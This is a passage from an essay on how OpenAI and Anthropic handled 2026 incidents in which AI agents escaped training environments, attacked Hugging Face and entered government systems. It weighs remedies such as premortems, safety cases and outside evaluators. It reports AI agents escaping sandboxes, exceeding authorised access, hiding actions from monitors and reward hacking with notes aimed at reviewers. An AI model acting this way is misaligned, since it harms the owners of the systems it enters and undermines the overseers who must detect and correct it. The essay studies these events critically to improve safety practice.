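By comparison, there is little direct evidence about enthusiasm. Critics noticed it mostly in OpenAI's publicity. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident under a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address it. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He may be right that the company saw a chance to advertise how capable its models were, which would be a good example of criti-hype. But an announcement on 21 July isn't evidence of what the on-call staff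 were thinking on 27 June. To blame enthusiasm for their decision, we would need to know that staff who were keener on the models were more willing to let the test continue, and OpenAI has published nothing that would show this.

### Pauses and disclosures

Both companies also responded in ways that showed some awareness of danger. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the model mainly responsible for the attack. It then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

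In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody had tuned the system to this incident, so this detection is better evidence of improvement than the replay. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

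Later that month, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, because it gave up a planned product over a specific fault. It is less clear what the company would have done if a rival had been about to release something better.

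OpenAI has been slower to tell the people affected. During training in June, its models got into several Australian government websites without permission. In the worst case, an experimental model looking for data on skin medicine spending downloaded internal files from a Medicare statistics service. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records. The company apologised on 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner, according to Smartmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

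During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. More than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It reported finding no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

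On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

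## What makes a confident organisation look for failure?

OpenAI's responders had found the agents' message board by 27 June, but the test continued by default. Organisations that handle dangerous technology have tried several ways to make people look for failure and act on what they find. Most studies of these remedies measure how confident people say they are, or how many problems they can list. Hardly any measure accidents, which are too rare to count in an experiment. Suppose a plant has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a remedy halves that risk. If researchers followed 200 plants with the remedy and 200 without it for 40 years, they would expect four accidents in the first group and eight in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

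### Imagining that the project has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for teams that have become attached to a plan. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) argues that many projects fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. A premortem makes it safer to speak because everyone is asked to explain an imagined failure, so a good explanation looks clever rather than disloyal.

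Once the team has heard the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons, including those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason in turn until all the reasons have been recorded. The manager then reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

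In one premortem, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that a program for planning air campaigns would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. People in the room already knew about both the problem and the solution. A premortem is good at bringing out such knowledge, but it can't reveal a fault that nobody present suspects.

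Klein supported the method with a figure that people still repeat. He wrote that research from 1989 had found that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". In *The premortem*, Collins checked this against the original paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Their participants gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the experiment does not support the word "correctly", and the extra reasons may have been irrelevant.

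*Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992) measured the quality of planning ideas as well as their number. Sixty-four people, with an average of 20 years' business experience, wrote plans for small companies, once looking ahead and once looking back from an imagined future in which the company had succeeded. Looking back produced an average of 15.0 planning statements, compared with 13.5 for looking ahead, but two retired planning executives rated the individual statements no higher. Nor did it lead people to name more conditions for the company to monitor. This result doesn't support Klein's claim that a premortem makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble. But these planners were explaining a success, and explaining a failure might have given them more to watch for.

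### Does lower confidence change anything?

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 by asking 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, students who did a premortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. Their renewed confidence may have been justified if their solutions were good, but the plan was never tested in an outbreak.

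Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students judging a cybersecurity plan. Imagining failure lowered their confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In a further experiment with 43 students, doing the exercise in groups lowered confidence no more than doing it alone.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, which the student experiments could not establish. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) tested this by comparing predictions with results. It asked 481 American lawyers for their minimum goal in a coming case and how likely they were to achieve it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no more accurate. Asking some of them to list reasons they might fall short did not make their estimates more accurate. Writing such a list is less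 vivid than a premortem, but the lawyers were professionals with something at stake, which makes them a better comparison for engineers judging their own project than students judging someone else's.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) examined how people respond to a premortem. In four studies with 2,345 participants, people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made them blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they did no more than the others to improve their results. Engineers who reacted this way might imagine a fire, blame it on a freak storm and leave a leaking valve alone. However, engineers can do more to prevent a failure than people predicting a basketball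 game, because they can change the design.

Two experiments came closer to measuring performance. In one, which Collins describes, Gallop and colleagues (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Premortem teams named more risks that judges considered both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. They were also better at spotting the serious surprises that had hit the real project. This is good evidence that a premortem can help teams anticipate specific problems, though the participants formed only about 20 teams and all of them worked on the same torpedo.

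In a 2017 master's thesis, *Improving Planning*, Peabody had 52 Army cadets attempt six field exercises in teams, using a premortem for half of them. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach, and they took no longer. (*Premortem light* (2016), apparently an account of the same test, reports 48 cadets.) Peabody also compared premortems with asking people to imagine the worst case. The premortem produced more reasons for failure in one experiment, but in another the number of reasons or solutions did not differ significantly. Asking a team for the worst case may therefore provide much of the benefit of a premortem.

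Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in the US government, warn that the results may leak and that participants may water down a plan or drag out the process, trying in vain to remove every risk. They therefore held theirs quietly within a trusted group and kept no written record. This probably makes people more candid, but if the plan later goes wrong, nobody can check whether someone had pointed out the fault or who decided to ignore it.

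### Dissent that people mean

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan even if she privately supports it. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to keep working together, which may help explain why organisations like consensus.

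In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether dissent has to be sincere to help a group. One member of each group argued for a minority position, either because they held it or because they had been asked to play devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the position. In a related experiment by Nemeth, a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. Perhaps people can dismiss a devil's advocate's objections as part of the role, but find it harder to ignore a colleague who risks being disliked.

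If this result holds outside the laboratory, managers would do better to protect people who are already worried than to appoint someone to act worried. But sincere dissent isn't enough on its own. Roger Boisjoly was sincere in his memo about the shuttle's O-rings, as was the engineer who warned about the operators' mistake before the Three Mile Island accident, but both organisations left the warnings unresolved.

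Barkett and colleagues propose rules for this situation. Staff would put a safety objection on record, managers would have to answer it in writing, and the objection would go up a reporting chain separate from the one under pressure to deliver. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to accept and reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. Neither paper tests its proposal, but a written reply takes little effort, and it would have forced someone at Babcock & Wilcox to explain why operators did not need new instructions. The rules also depend on having worried people on the staff, so a company whose safety researchers keep resigning would benefit less.

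### Organisations that expect trouble

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which seemed to have few accidents for such dangerous work. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described what these "high-reliability organisations" had in common. The first trait they listed was "preoccupation with failure", which means treating a small lapse as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system.

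A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson once reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the tool was found. The next day, his superiors commended him at a ceremony on deck. An organisation that wants to hear about mistakes has to make it worthwhile to admit them, and the Navy did so even though the tool had hurt nobody.

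In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues objected that the organisations in this research had unusually stable tasks and well-understood technology. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft thousands of times, so it can learn from small errors, whereas an AI company may replace a model before anyone has learned much about it. The carrier could also stop flying in peacetime, but might not have done so during a battle. Leveson and her colleagues added that reliability is different from safety, because a system can cause an accident even when every part works as its designers intended.

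The Berkeley researchers also picked organisations with good records and didn't compare them with similar ones that had disasters, so they can't tell us whether the others were just as preoccupied with failure.

The US Navy's submarines offer better evidence, because losses can be compared before and after a change in safety practice. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The Navy then set up SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documentary proof that the parts keeping the sea out of a submarine meet their specifications. Yearly training also reminds staff of the loss of the Thresher, so that decades of safe voyages don't make flooding seem remote. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified under the programme. Better designs probably account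 for some of the improvement, as the early submarines were primitive. Leveson's objection also applies here, because flooding is a stable and familiar danger.

AI companies have begun to look for small failures in a similar way. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking, including notes in the model's code addressed to a reviewer nobody had mentioned. In April the company froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It withdrew more than 10% of the environments until staff had fixed faults such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating.

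To test what such faults can do, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 environments in which it knew models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved nearly as badly. This supports the idea that fixing small faults prevents bigger ones, though the company was testing its own remedy and the attacks were simulated.

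However, Anthropic admits that the search for failures had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and its models broke into real systems during such evaluations. People can be preoccupied with failure in work they know to be risky and still assume that closely related work is safe.

### Writing down why a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, an aircraft's safety case might include the claim that leaking fuel will not start a fire because it can't reach anything hot, with drawings, leak records and inspections of real pipes as evidence. The people who want to operate the system have to show that it is safe, whereas on the night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who opposed it had to show that it was dangerous. Britain made safety cases compulsory for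 offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft also had a safety case. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The safety case, completed the year before the fire, had been the best opportunity to find this flaw.

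According to Haddon-Cave, the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the documents rated the crucial fire hazard as improbable. The flying record was less relevant than it seemed, since the air force had added air-to-air refuelling only in 1982. Kroll and colleagues describe the general problem as carrying out risk management for its own sake, after it has stopped reducing risk.

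Anyone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to find evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would concentrate on danger, but a change of name is a weak remedy. Leveson has argued for trying to show that the system is unsafe, which gives an engineer a reason to inspect the hot duct.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce safety cases for training the most advanced models. Training is a sensible stage to choose because OpenAI's agents had reached the internet during training in May, long before any release. But a model changes as it trains, so evidence about last week's version may not apply to this week's. AI developers also have no equivalent of 40 years of leak records. And a safety case will do little to restrain a confident company unless somebody outside the project can reject it.

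Such a case would be more convincing if it included evidence from attempts to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to first have the model try to break out of the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access. They should also check that the tasks can be solved, since impossible tasks can lead the model to cheat. A failed escape is reassuring only if the model tried hard, and even then a more capable model might succeed next month.

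### Letting outsiders investigate

Airlines learn from one another's failures partly because outsiders investigate those failures. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board works independently of both the industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and publishes its findings in full. It can only recommend changes, but once a report is public, a manufacturer can't easily treat the accident as a private matter, and its rivals can check their own aircraft for the same fault.

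Aviation also collects reports of events that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Two years later the FAA and NASA set up a confidential system through which anyone in aviation can report a mistake with some protection from punishment. Barkett and colleagues recommend both kinds of institution for AI.

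Flying has become far safer since then, but engines, radar and training have also improved, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from investigating accidents. An investigation can also take too long to prevent the next accident. The second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, before the inquiry into the first crash had finished.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company while it develops and tests a model, which is meant to help them see problems earlier. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators when Dario Amodei proposed the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can usually ask them to leave. Barkett and colleagues also want evaluators to have access that doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation, funding from elsewhere, and the freedom to publish what they find.

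The pilot review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the company's internal systems. That is much better evidence that a remedy works than a change in how confident people say they are, but a pilot is far less than a permanent presence. Anthropic said at the end of August that it was planning to work with METR on an independent review of the break-ins by its own models.

Evaluators who stay for years may also come to trust the company too much. Barkett and colleagues describe how decades of mostly successful cooperation between Boeing and the FAA replaced independent checks. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who raised concerns about certifying the 737 MAX. Evaluators could guard against this by rotating their staff and by publishing disagreements as well as conclusions.

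### The cost of false alarms

These remedies all produce warnings, and most warnings about rare disasters are false. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, argues that NASA could have prevented the Challenger disaster only by attending to every warning that looked as serious as the O-ring problem did, which would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings. The argument is less persuasive for the flights after April 1985, because few warnings come with damage that exceeds the organisation's own limit.

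False alarms also wear down the people who check them. Suppose a company runs 100,000 training tasks, 100 of which are dangerous. Its monitor flags 95 of the dangerous ones, but also 2% of the harmless ones, or about 2,000. Only about one alert in 22 is real. If reviewers get used to this and approve a third of the alerts without checking them properly, they will stop about 63 dangerous tasks instead of 95. If the monitor flagged only 0.2% of harmless tasks, about one alert in three would be real, and reviewers would have much more reason to take alerts seriously.

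Something like this happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged flawed training environments but human reviewers in some cases dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make them more precise. If it only makes them harder to dismiss, reviewers will spend more time on sound environments, and the company was already producing new environments faster than it could check them.
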